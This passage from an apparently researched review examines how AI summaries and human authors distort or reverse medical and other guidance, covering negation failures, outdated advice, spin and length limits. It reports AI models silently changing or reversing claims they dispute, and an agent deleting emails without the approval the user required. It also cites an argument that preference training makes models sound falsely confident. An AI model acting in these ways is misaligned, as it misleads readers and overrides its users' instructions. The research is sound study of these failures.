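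The *Guardian* also found that repeating a search could produce a different summary drawn from different sources. This makes it plausible that Google's system chose a poor source, and less likely that it answered purely from memory. But Search Engine Journal's account does not name the pages behind the advice on fat, so it does not show whether the system chose poor sources or misrepresented what they said. It also does not name any guideline that the summary claimed to report. The summary therefore reversed standard advice, but may not have reversed the text it was based on.

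About a week after the investigation appeared, Stuff (2026) reported that Google had turned off AI Overviews for certain medical searches. This protects people who make those searches, but it does not show what went wrong.

Another of the *Guardian*'s examples falls outside the definition because the error was about what a test detects and did not reverse any recommendation. A summary listed the pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. The head of the Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, called this completely wrong, and a clear result might falsely reassure a woman who believed the summary.

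### Researchers who cite critics as supporters

People also reverse the claims of sources they cite, even in peer-reviewed journals. The Hawthorne effect, named after studies at an American factory in the 1920s and 1930s, is the idea that people behave differently when they know someone is observing them. In *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, Letrud and Hernes (2019) studied three articles that criticised this idea. They read 613 later articles that cited the critiques.

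| Critique | Articles that cited it | Rejected the effect | Neutral | Accepted the effect | Cited the critique as support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franke and Kaul, 1978 | 277 | 17 | 63 | 197 | 189 |
| Jones, 1992 | 140 | 18 | 19 | 103 | 60 |
| Wickström and Bendix, 2000 | 196 | 5 | 23 | 168 | 155 |

The last column is a subset of the one before it. Of the 613 articles, 404 (66%) cited a critique of the effect as if it supported the effect. Letrud and Hernes suspect that many of the authors had not read or understood the critique they cited.

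The 66% needs careful interpretation. Few of these articles explicitly described the critique as evidence for the Hawthorne effect. Most cited it while discussing how to avoid the effect in their own research, which implies that the effect is real. Franke and Kaul's article was mainly a statistical reanalysis of the factory data and dealt with the effect only briefly. Researchers convinced by a critique would also have little reason to mention the effect, so they are probably missing from the count.

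Letrud and Hernes call this "citation diversion", a term from the neurologist Steven Greenberg's 2009 study of how citations can give a claim unearned authority. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* summarises other distortions that Greenberg described. Authors can ignore papers that weaken a belief, repeat the belief in papers that contain no data on it, or turn a hypothesis into a fact simply by citing it. The paper describes the same pattern in research on removing tumours that have spread to the lungs. In a network of 72 studies, an article that questioned whether the operation works received only two citations.

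Citing a critical paper as if it supported a belief reverses the source. Ignoring the paper also strengthens the belief, but this is closer to the selective reporting that studies of spin describe. A reader could detect the reversal by opening the cited paper, but would have to survey the whole field to detect the omission.

*Case study in major quotation errors* (Stang, Jonas and Poole, 2018) examined how later authors misquoted a critical commentary on the Newcastle–Ottawa scale, a checklist for judging the quality of observational studies.

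Such famous critiques are probably much worse affected than ordinary papers. *MyCites*, a proposal for marking inaccurate citations, describes a study of 306 citations in ecology. In 7.2% of them, the cited article did not support the claim at all. In another 11.1%, the citing authors chose one interpretation of an article that could also be read in other ways, including the opposite way. Reversals can only fall within these two groups, so they must be far rarer than 66% in ordinary ecology citations.

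### Outdated advice given as current

A model's training data may include several editions of the same guideline. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested which edition models' answers follow. It turned 721 differences between older and newer guidelines into multiple-choice questions. Each question offered the current advice, the outdated advice, two wrong answers and "I don't know". The models answered without seeing either guideline. The table shows four of the 14 models.

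| Model | Current advice | Superseded advice | Wrong answers | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 15% | 3% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 17% | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 8% | 2% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% | 27% | 16% | 4% |

The remaining answers, about 9% for the three GPT models, were invalid.

GPT-5 chose the superseded advice about five times as often as the two wrong answers combined, so its mistakes were mostly old advice, not random guesses. GPT-4o gave less superseded advice, mainly because it often declined to answer. When it chose one of the four medical options, it picked the superseded one 14% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5.

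Accuracy on current advice fell gradually for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text because people have had less time to cite them. Consistent with this, Vladika and colleagues found that older Cochrane reviews tended to appear more often than newer ones in the public training data of the OLMo 2 model.

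Models are also unreliable on old editions, so outdated knowledge does not fully explain their errors. When Guan and colleagues asked what an earlier edition had advised, the models were 25 to 54% as accurate as they were on current advice. Giving them search tools changed the results by between −3% and +14%, so internet access does not guarantee the right edition.

Vladika and colleagues asked eight models 512 questions on which Cochrane reviewers had changed their verdict. The models gave the outdated verdict in 32 to 41% of answers, but there were only three possible verdicts, so random guessing would produce the outdated one a third of the time. The models also did little better than chance on the new verdicts, which suggests that they mostly did not know the answers. The results are therefore weak evidence that the models had memorised the old verdicts.

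Wu and colleagues tested whether models reject outdated advice. They took 195 current recommendations on diabetes and on infectious diseases such as HIV, and wrote a contrary "outdated" version of each. They placed both versions in short patient scenarios, 4,290 in all, and asked seven models to endorse or reject the advice. GPT-4o endorsed the current advice 90% of the time but rejected the outdated advice only 39.5% of the time. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 92% and 28%.

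These two models seem inclined to agree with whatever advice they see. Ministral-8B, a small model, tended to reject advice instead. It rejected 80% of the outdated advice, but its overall score implies that it endorsed at most about 40% of the current advice. The models also contradicted themselves by endorsing both versions of the same advice. Even Ministral-8B, the most consistent, endorsed both in 34% of the pairs where it endorsed at least one.

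The researchers invented the outdated versions, so a model that accepted one was not necessarily recalling an old guideline. The study is better evidence that models accept plausible advice that contradicts current guidance. Models endorsed current advice more often when given the relevant current recommendations, but this did not always help them reject the outdated versions. For Llama-3-8B, the share of contradictory endorsements rose from 45% to 70%.

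Results are better when the task is to revise a recommendation using the new guideline. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, the small Qwen3-4B model reflected the change in 94.5% of cases where new advice had replaced old, though it fully incorporated only 41.1% of these changes. Across all types of change, 4.5% of its answers mixed incompatible parts of the two editions. Telling it to prioritize the new evidence cut this to 2.7%.

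Outdated advice can be hard to spot because it often comes with good reasons. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may support it with evidence that was valid under earlier standards. One of its examples is the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan, which a 2024 European urology guideline advised doctors to consider. A model that still gives such superseded advice could delay a better treatment or entry into a clinical trial.

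Most of these studies do not separate reversals from other changes in a recommendation. A new edition may raise a dose, lower a threshold or add a group of patients, and a model that misses such a change gives outdated advice without reversing anything. Wu and colleagues put a change from "may consider" to "should recommend", which affects only the strength of the advice, in the same category as a change from "not recommended" to "recommended", which reverses it.

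### Many cases, few rates

Nobody appears to have published a measure of how often AI summaries of guidance reverse its recommendations. The vaping and pancreatic cancer cases show that AI systems can give reversed advice, but journalists chose them as striking examples, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. The BBC's reviewers found significant issues in 51% of answers and factual errors in 19%, but these figures don't separate reversed recommendations from other errors, such as wrong dates.

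Zeng and colleagues come closest to measuring how often models reverse recommendations. The model that judged the answers could label an error "wrong revision direction", but they do not list this label among the common errors. The judge also recorded whether each answer reflected the direction or meaning of the change, and 2.0% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers and 12.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's did not. The true reversal rates for this task are probably well below these figures, because many of the failures would have involved changes to a dose, a threshold or a population.

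GPT-4o-mini's 6% error rate on American Heart Association recommendations may be closer to a measure of how often it gets the direction of a recommendation wrong, since in most of its errors it apparently failed to accept advice the guideline gave. But GPT-4o-mini is an older model, and the test did not ask it to write summaries.

If reversals are rare, small studies will tend to miss them. If a model reversed 1% of the recommendations it summarised, a study would need about 300 summaries to have a 95% chance of finding at least one reversal, and many more to estimate the rate precisely. The pharmacists who checked GPT-4's rewrite of the injectable medicines guide compared 153 subsections.

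A rare error can still reach many people. Ahrefs, a company that sells search data, analyzed 146 million search results pages and found that 44.1% of medical queries triggered an AI Overview, according to Search Engine Journal. At that rate, if one Overview in a thousand reversed the advice, a million medical searches would produce about 440 reversed answers.

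## How language models process negation and why they fail

Dropping a "not" is the simplest way to reverse a recommendation. Several groups have studied how models handle negation in simpler tasks than summarising guidance, and some have examined the models' internal workings to find out why they get it wrong.

### Repeating the answer that "not" rules out

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built 105,048 pairs of questions that differ only in a negation, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid is a good answer to the second. They asked eight models the two questions separately. When a model answered the first question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question 37 to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet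 5.

When the models did change their answer, they nearly always gave something of the right kind, such as another city. They repeated the original answer more often when their confidence in it was higher. This is odd, because higher confidence that the capital is Madrid ought to make that answer easier to avoid.

The questions are also odd, since hardly anyone wants to know what is not the capital of Spain. A model might reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake and answer the usual question. Yoon and colleagues screened the questions for grammar and clarity but deliberately ignored whether they sounded natural. Some of the repetition may therefore be a misplaced attempt to help, and the 52% does not mean that GPT-5.6 Luna would reverse half of all negated instructions.

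### From "not" to "Paris"

Yoon and colleagues then traced the computation inside four open models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 12B. Such a model passes a prompt through a stack of layers and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from one token to another, and neurons then adjust the numbers. The numbers at the last token determine the answer. For the question about Spain, the process runs roughly as follows:

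1. Without a negation, attention heads at the last token draw on the word "Spain" and retrieve "Madrid".
2. When the question contains "not", information about it passes to the words "the capital of" in the early layers, and from there to the last token in the middle layers. It shifts the numbers in much the same direction whatever the question is about. Yoon and colleagues call this shift the negation signal.
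3. The signal weakens the heads that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens others that keep the answer to the right kind, in this case a city.
4. A small set of neurons promotes a particular city, such as Paris.

One test of whether the signal matters was to subtract it in cases where Gemma had handled the negation correctly. Gemma went back to the original answer in 42% of these cases, compared with 5% when the signal was left alone. The same subtraction had much less effect on Qwen3.5-9B and almost none on Llama 3.1 8B, so this account fits Gemma best.

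No step in this process identifies the answers that the question excludes. The neurons tend to promote the same few candidates whatever the original answer was. If a model tends to answer such questions with "Paris", it may get "What is not the capital of Spain?" right and the same question about France wrong. Yoon and colleagues did find that models repeated the original answer more often when it was also their most common answer to negated questions of that type.

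The process also runs when the model fails, but more weakly. Negation cut the share of attention that one head in Gemma gave to "Spain"-type words from 36% to 9% when the model went on to answer correctly, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated itself. Doubling the effect of the negation on 256 selected neurons changed about 41% of the repeated answers.

The evidence is mixed on whether failures occur because the original answer is too strong for the signal to overcome. The link with confidence supports this explanation, but a more direct test did not. Yoon and colleagues found that the retrieval heads contributed no more to the original answer in the failures than in the successes, in any of the four models. Whatever makes some answers hard to change may lie outside the retrieval heads.

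### Whether people do it differently

In classic psychological accounts, a person who hears "the door is not open" first thinks of an open door and then revises the picture. Yoon and colleagues argue that a person can use the original answer to work out what to exclude, whereas their models suppress that answer and boost a favoured one.

The contrast is tentative because Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested no people in *How Language Models Process Negation*, and the research they cite doesn't settle how people process negation. Later studies suggest that the two steps overlap and depend on context. According to the paper, some neuroscientists argue that people build a representation of the negated idea itself.

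### Models that register "not" and still answer wrongly

In a study published in May 2026, five months before that of Yoon and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues gave six open models 648 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They then compared the probabilities the models assigned to a right and a wrong next word. The right word was more probable in 92 to 97% of the sentences without a negation but only 45 to 58% of those with one, about what chance would produce.

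Yet in 95 to 98% of the pairs, the negation moved the model's preference in the right direction. For example, a model might rate "frog" fifty times as likely as "mammal" without the "not" and three times as likely with it. The model has responded to the negation, but it still answers "frog". (This measure counts any shift in the right direction, however small, so it shows that models register the negation but not that they understand it well.)

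Zhou and colleagues attribute these failures to attention heads in the later layers, which follow simple associations such as that between amphibians and frogs. When they switched off attention in those layers, accuracy on negated sentences rose to between 64 and 69%. They also tested versions of the OLMo 2 model saved at different stages of training. Accuracy on negated sentences fell sharply at first and then recovered, so the shortcut seems to form early, perhaps as the model learns which words go together.

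The two studies disagree about how models process negation when they get it right. Zhou and colleagues found that attention in the middle layers mostly builds up the negated idea, such as "solid" for "not gas". They saw signs of this in over 80% of examples, and signs of the model suppressing words like "gas" in just over 30%. Yoon and colleagues emphasized suppression more. The two groups used different prompts and mostly different models, and both found some of each process. They agree that a model can register a "not" and still produce the answer it rules out, which is the point that matters most for guidance.

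### "Should" and "should not"

In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) used a task closer to advice than questions about capitals and frogs. They gave 23 models 14 ethical dilemmas and asked each model whether it agreed with a proposed decision. One version said that the people involved should do something, such as rob a store, and another said that they should not. A model that answers consistently should agree with one and disagree with the other, so the two columns below should add up to about 100%.

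| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese commercial | 31% | 73% |
| US commercial | 25% | 60% |
| Small open models | 29% | 20% |

When a proposal said that someone "should not" take an action, Elkins and Chun counted a model's disagreement as endorsement of the action. By that count, the small open models endorsed the action 80% of the time, compared with 40% for the US commercial models and 27% for the Chinese ones. Elkins and Chun suggest that the small models react to "rob the store" and ignore the "not".

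Some of these models may simply disagree with almost anything. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on yes-or-no questions about whether a conclusion follows from premises in the prompt. Most of the models leaned towards one answer regardless of the logic. Llama 3.2 3B, which Elkins and Chun also tested, was right 77% of the time when the correct answer was "no" and 25% of the time when it was "yes". A bias towards "no" would produce low figures in both columns of the table even if a model had no special difficulty with negation. This bias probably does not explain all the results, because Gemma 3 4B was also in both studies and leaned slightly towards "yes" on the logic questions.

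Commercial models also had trouble with Hasan and colleagues' questions. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 78% of the time when the question began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but 21% of the time when it began "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that". Part of this drop may come from how the answers were marked. Hasan and colleagues point out that "Is it not correct that…?" often invites agreement in everyday English. A person might well give the answer marked wrong too.

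In Elkins and Chun's study, Gemini 3 Flash answered consistently under every framing of the decision. For Grok 4.1, the gap between its highest and lowest endorsement rates across framings averaged 48 percentage points without reasoning and 23 with it. Hasan and colleagues turned reasoning off wherever they could, so their results may understate how well the same models perform with reasoning on.

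Hasan and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Truong and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Without instruction tuning (training to follow instructions), larger models were no better than smaller ones at noticing negation, and sometimes worse. That finding is now mainly of historical interest. In Yoon and colleagues' test, larger versions of Gemma 3 repeated the original answer less often, with rates of 61% for the smallest, 53% for the middle size and 37% for the largest.

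### Translation keeps the "not"

Despite these failures, language models are very good at translating negated sentences. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models on 216 sentences in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, each in an affirmative and a negated version, such as "Schneider did not testify via videolink". The models preserved whether a sentence was affirmative or negated in at least 97% of translations from English and at least 93% of translations into English.

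In Yoon and colleagues' study, four of these models (Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B) repeated the original answer in 47 to 71% of cases. Because the models are the same, the contrast must come from the task.

Nguyen and colleagues also found a direction inside each model that controls negation. Adding or subtracting this direction while Gemma 3 12B translated short English sentences inserted a "not" in 99% of affirmative sentences and removed it from 95% of negated ones. Random changes of the same size typically inserted no negations but removed up to 8% of those present, depending on the model and language. If ordinary errors in summaries resemble these random changes, "do not offer" would become "offer" more often than the reverse, though nobody has tested this.

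The translation test was fairly easy. The sentences stood alone, and Nguyen and colleagues discarded any whose negated version was unnatural or ambiguous. They used only plain negations such as "not", whereas guidelines also use "avoid", "contraindicated" or "not routinely". Most models probably also had no strong bias towards the opposite meaning, for example on whether Schneider testified by video.

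### Copying, recall and belief

These results suggest that a model may be more likely to reverse a recommendation when it answers from memory, or when the recommendation contradicts something it learned firmly in training, than when it can copy the wording from a text it has been given. This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which compared these conditions directly or tested summaries of guidance.

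The part about memory needs some qualification, because only two of the six existing collections from which Yoon and colleagues drew their questions rely purely on what the model remembers. The table shows how often each model repeated its original answer.

| Collection | Where the model finds the answer | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Memory | 45% | 34% |
| RippleEdits | Memory | 56% | 49% |
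| PhantomWiki | Documents about invented people | 61% | 33% |
| SynthWorlds | Documents about invented people and places | 68% | 65% |
| GQA | A photograph | 39% | 26% |
| PTR | A picture of objects | 43% | 31% |

Memory does not seem to be the whole problem, because both models repeated themselves most on SynthWorlds, where the answer was in a document about people who do not exist. SynthWorlds has under 1% of all the pairs, but GPT-5.6 Luna also did badly on PhantomWiki. Hasan and colleagues also gave their models all the premises.

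A model's errors with negation may depend on whether it has to copy the "not" or apply it. A translator can write a "not" wherever the source has one. Someone who is asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" has to apply the negation and give an answer that doesn't contain it, and the most obvious answer, Madrid, is wrong. Summaries can involve either task. A model that condenses "Do not offer drug E for mild asthma" can keep the words "Do not offer". If a patient with mild asthma asks which drugs the guideline supports, the model has to apply the negation by leaving drug E out of its answer.

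On this view, pasting the guideline into a chatbot should help most when the user asks for a summary that stays close to the original wording. Reversals could still occur. GPT-4 changed "hypotension" to "hypertension" even though it had been given the injectable medicines guide.

The part about belief is plausible but has even less direct support. Yoon and colleagues found a link between confidence and repetition, and Zhou and colleagues found shortcut associations. Both findings suggest that belief plays a role, but neither group gave models a text that contradicted what the models had learned. Guidance does this whenever a panel stops recommending a popular treatment, as happened with tight control of blood sugar in critically ill patients after trials found evidence against it.

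### An experiment on guidance

A direct test would start with several hundred real recommendations. For each one, researchers would write a second version that reverses the direction and changes nothing else, then copy both versions with an invented drug in place of the real one. Before showing a model any of these texts, they would ask it repeatedly what it would advise, to measure how strongly its answers already favored or opposed the treatment.

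Each model would translate the recommendation in each text, summarise the section around it, and answer a patient's question about it. In a fourth condition, the model would get only the title of the real guideline and say from memory what the guideline recommends. Clinicians who did not know which version the model had received would record the direction of the model's advice, separately for the typical patient and for any patient covered by an exception.

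The competing explanations predict different patterns of reversal. If negation itself is the difficulty, models should turn "do not offer" into "offer" much more often than the reverse, even for invented drugs. If prior associations from training are the cause, reversals should occur in both directions, always towards the advice those associations favour, and should mostly disappear when the drug is invented. If the difficulty is in applying a negation, answers to patients should contain more reversals than translations of the same text. Memory would be a separate cause if models reversed more advice when given only the title than when given the actual text.

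The researchers would need about 770 outputs in each condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a reversal rate of 1% from one of 3%.

They would also have to allow for models that detect the altered advice and correct it deliberately. If the altered text recommends a dangerous treatment, a model may report the safer advice because it treats the text as mistaken. That summary is still unfaithful, but the fault is different from losing a "not". Half of the prompts could therefore invite the model to add a separate note if it disagrees with the guideline. If reversals were much rarer with those prompts, many of the reversals under the other prompts were probably deliberate corrections.

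## Which errors people and models make for the same reasons

If people and models distort sources for the same reasons, a remedy that works for one should help the other. For example, a chatbot developer could learn from a press office that has learned to keep caveats in its releases. But if the reasons differ, the same remedy may not help, even when the mistakes look similar.

### The argument for shared causes

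The argument has four steps:

1. People and models make similar errors. Both broaden conclusions, leave out conditions, make weak claims firmer and sometimes reverse what a source says.
2. They work in similar circumstances. Both start from sources that may already contain spin, both have to shorten them, and both write for an audience that prefers some kinds of answer to others. Models also learned to write from human text, so they may have picked up human habits.
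3. Each of these circumstances can cause the errors in step 1.
4. So at least some of the errors have the same causes in people and models.

Good evidence supports the first step, and there is little reason to dispute the second. The third is the most doubtful, and it has to hold separately for people and for models.

The main objection is that similar output does not show a similar process. For example, a person and a model may both answer "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of Spain, but Yoon and colleagues found that models produce this answer by suppressing "Madrid" rather than by working out what to exclude.

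Even two models can make the same error for different reasons. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise documents whose claims the models normally treat as false, and had some of them reason in writing first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually argued that the document was misinformation and then did not report its claim as written. When GPT-4o changed a claim, it typically wrote only about structure and style in its reasoning. If two language models differ this much, a press officer could make the same error for yet another reason.

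However, two different processes can respond to the same circumstance. A press officer with 300 words may cut a caveat because it is dull, and a model with the same limit may cut it because the summaries in its training data seldom included caveats. The word limit is a cause in both cases, and relaxing it might help in both. But this shared cause gives no reason to expect that a training course for press officers would work as a prompt. The most useful evidence therefore comes from experiments that change one circumstance and test whether the errors change with it.

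### Distortion that is already in the source

If people and models inherit distortion from a source, removing the spin from that source should change how both interpret it. In the 2014 trial by Boutron and colleagues, clinicians rated a treatment's benefit 0.71 points out of 10 higher when the abstract contained spin than when the spin had been removed.

Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, gave 22 models the same 30 pairs of cancer abstracts, each with an original and a rewritten version. The abstracts use labels such as "treatment A" instead of the treatments' names, and the two versions differ in length by at most 25 words. In one pair, about advanced breast cancer, the disease progressed at an 8% lower rate with treatment A than with the comparison drug, but the confidence interval ran from 26% lower to 14% higher. The original abstract concluded that treatment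 A was "at least as effective" as the other drug, while the rewritten one concluded that it was "not more effective".

Yun and colleagues first asked the models whether each abstract contained spin. The models averaged 67% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 97%, followed by GPT-4o Mini with 85%, while the weakest models gave the same answer for every abstract. Models with extra training on medical text averaged 63%, about the same as general models whose weights are also public (64%).

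The models then answered the same five questions as the clinicians. They rated the treatment's benefit 3.38 points higher on average after a spun abstract than after its rewritten version, nearly five times the clinicians' difference. All 22 models showed a larger difference than the clinicians, including those that were good at detecting spin. A model can evidently recognise spin when asked about it and still fail to allow for it when asked something else. *When Helpfulness Backfires* similarly reports that models went along with illogical medical requests although they had the knowledge to see the flaw.

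Part of the 3.38-point gap may be reasonable, because the two versions in a pair contain slightly different information. In the breast cancer pair, the rewritten abstract adds death rates and a nonsignificant outcome that the original left out, so even a perfect reader might rate the treatment lower. These differences cannot explain why the gap was so much larger for models than for clinicians, who read the same pairs. Perhaps clinicians distrust abstracts in general and discount both versions.

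Changing the prompt made a large difference to the models' ratings. Yun and colleagues told each model whether the abstract contained spin, using either the correct answer or the model's own earlier answer. They also asked the model to look for spin before rating the treatment. For one trial of an addition to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix, GPT-4o Mini's ratings with the ordinary prompt were 7 for the spun abstract and 3 for the rewritten one. When it looked for spin first, they were 4 and 2.

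They repeated the tests on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. The table shows how many points spin added to the average benefit rating in each set.

| Prompt | 30 cancer pairs | 150 other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| With the model's own verdict on spin | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| With the correct verdict on spin | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Look for spin, then rate | 1.14 | Somewhat reduced |
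| Clinicians, for comparison | 0.71 | Not tested |

The second set is weaker evidence because GPT-4o, not a human expert, wrote the versions without spin and may have left some in. The models also detected spin less accurately in this set, at 60% on average, which may be why their own verdicts did not help.

The most relevant test for summaries of guidance is whether a model passes spin on. Yun and colleagues asked all 22 models to summarize the cancer abstracts in plain language for a fifth-grader. Three of the models then rated the treatments from these summaries alone, so any difference due to spin must have come through in the summaries. Summaries of spun abstracts scored higher for benefit than summaries of abstracts rewritten without spin, by 2.47 points when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the judge, 3.59 with GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 with a medical model, OpenBioLLM 70B.

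The size of the effect depended much more on which model judged the summaries than on which model wrote them. All three judges were themselves susceptible to spin, and no patients or other lay readers took part. The result therefore shows that spin remains in simplified summaries, but provides little evidence of how much it would mislead a patient. Yun and colleagues could not tell whether the models amplified the spin or only repeated it. All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

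A larger study, by Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) in *The Lancet Digital Health*, tested outright false advice. Physicians took real hospital discharge notes and inserted one invented recommendation into each. One note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* The researchers also used 140 health myths from social media and 300 invented case descriptions. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, an account of the study's method, says the basic prompt asked 20 models to identify any incorrect or fabricated information.

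The models accepted the false claim in 50,108 of 158,000 basic prompts (31.7%), according to ConsultantLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports a rate of 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for social media. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concludes in Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) that what matters to the models is "less whether a claim is correct than how it is written".

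The contrast between 46.1% and 8.9% does not establish the effect of authority, because the claims differed as well as the style. Some of the social media myths were crude, such as the medical use of rectal garlic, and models have probably seen many of them debunked, whereas advice to avoid citrus before a laboratory test sounds like something a hospital might say. Keeping the claim the same and changing only the prompt is a fairer test. Models accepted a claim more often when the prompt added that a senior clinician endorsed it, but acceptance fell to 11.9% when the prompt added that many people believed it.

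Larger models accepted fewer of the false claims. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) accepted over 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted under 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* compares the models' deference to that of ordinary healthcare consumers. This is a reasonable guess, but the article gives no figures for people who read the same notes.

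A model that repeats its source's error is still summarizing faithfully. A summary of the discharge note should report the advice about milk, preferably with a warning. The study is evidence that models often fail to notice an error before repeating it, which is how inherited distortion spreads.

### Claims that models change instead of passing on

Inheritance cannot fully explain these errors, because Zahraei and colleagues found that models are also less faithful to documents whose claims they would dispute. The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two versions differed only in whether the claim agreed with what models normally say. Every model they tested was less faithful to the version that disagreed, by 4 to 32 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, and larger models within a family tended to have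 larger gaps.

Some unfaithful summaries softened "confirmed" to "claims", some called the document satire, and some reported the opposite of its conclusion without any sign that the model had changed it. The gap nearly disappeared on political, moral and unsettled scientific questions, where a model has no firm answer of its own.

This suggests a way to reconcile the two sets of results, although no study has tested it. Models may repeat errors that sound plausible, such as the one about cold milk, but alter claims that contradict something they learned firmly. If so, they would repeat most spin, because spin is usually a modest exaggeration of a believable result. They would be most likely to alter recommendations that overturn familiar advice.

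Reversals may also be rarer in ordinary text than in these constructed documents. When seven of the models summarised 328 real posts containing health misinformation, only 2 of 4,592 summaries silently reversed the claim, though softening was much more common. But the posts were informal and less forceful than the constructed documents. Guidelines are closer in style to the constructed documents, so the low rate for posts is only mildly reassuring.

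### What a length limit removes first

If brevity itself causes errors, shorter summaries should omit more qualifications than longer ones. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, using financial documents, where, as in guidelines, a caveat can change what the reader should do. They took 300 sections of quarterly reports in which large American companies discuss their results, and 297 transcripts of calls with investors. A model condensed each one to a fixed number of bullet points, about 4 or 5% of the original length. Two other models then judged whether the company's outlook was good, neutral or bad.

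When GPT-5.4 mini wrote the summaries, the judgement changed for 31.5% of the reports. Some of that is noise, since the judging models also gave a different judgement 7.0% of the time when they reread the full report. For the calls, the figures were 24.9% and 5.7%.

Lee and colleagues also broke the reports into single facts and sorted them into headline facts, which gave the main message, and context facts, which were the caveats, comparisons and offsetting news needed to interpret it. Context made up 25% of the facts in the reports but only 9% in the summaries. Summaries of the calls lost less context because the calls were shorter, so more of each one fitted within the limit.

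Adding omitted context back to the summaries that had changed the readers' judgement restored the original judgement in 37% of the reports. Adding the same number of random or routine facts restored it in 16 to 19%, so extra text helped a little by itself and context helped more. The readers were all models, so human investors might react differently.

The length limit was only one cause of the changed judgements. When Lee and colleagues kept the same limit but told the model to select facts together with the details needed to interpret them, the share of changed judgements fell from 31.5% to 21.2%. A short summary can apparently hold more of what matters if the summariser chooses differently.

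Summaries also drop the conditions on an instruction. Systems that hold long conversations periodically replace the earlier part with a summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, inserted instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" into long conversations, and the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. In a separate test, an AI agent that was supposed to wait for approval before deleting emails deleted them without it in 30 of 100 sessions after such a summary, and in none before. The summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those 30.

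Length clearly contributed. In one set of conversations, the summaries kept about 90% of the instructions at 10,000 tokens, but the share fell as the conversations grew towards 100,000 tokens and the summaries stayed about the same size. These instructions were easier to lose than an exception in a guideline, because most were unrelated to the conversation around them. But a summary can omit either one and still leave the main task intact.

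Shortening a text does not always remove doubt. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, summarising removed conversational hedges from health video transcripts, but screening, another way to shorten them, did not significantly change any type of hedge. Rewording may cause some of the damage that people attribute to shortening.

The evidence on people is less direct. The wound care abstracts that Lockyer and colleagues examined reported a third as many outcomes as the main texts and were most likely to omit nonsignificant results. However, nobody had varied the word limit, and the abstracts' authors had their own reasons to prefer favourable results. A length limit alone should remove favourable and unfavourable results about equally. The models in the financial study came closer to that pattern, since some tended to make the outlook seem better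 and others worse. A length limit may therefore explain why both people and models omit qualifications, but it does not explain why abstracts written by people so consistently favour the treatment.

### What audiences reward

Researchers have to persuade journal editors, funders and the public that their work matters. Peters, Krauss and Braganza (2022), in *Generalization Bias in Science*, argue that all three groups encourage bold claims. Policymakers and the public want to know, for example, whether they should eat more food rich in antioxidants, and a statement about the participants in one trial does not answer that. Peters and colleagues doubt that most researchers exaggerate knowingly, and think the pressure works mainly by encouraging an unconscious habit of generalising.

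It is less certain that bold claims attract more news coverage, since exaggerated British press releases got little or no extra coverage in the studies by Sumner, Bratton, Adams and their colleagues. But researchers and press officers often assume that exaggeration helps, and a false belief about what journalists want could still lead them to drop caveats.

For models, the corresponding reward comes from preference training. Developers often use human raters' choices between answers to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers automatically. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident answer that is slightly wrong to an accurate one full of hedges, and that models learn to sound sure as a result. Experiments support only part of this argument.

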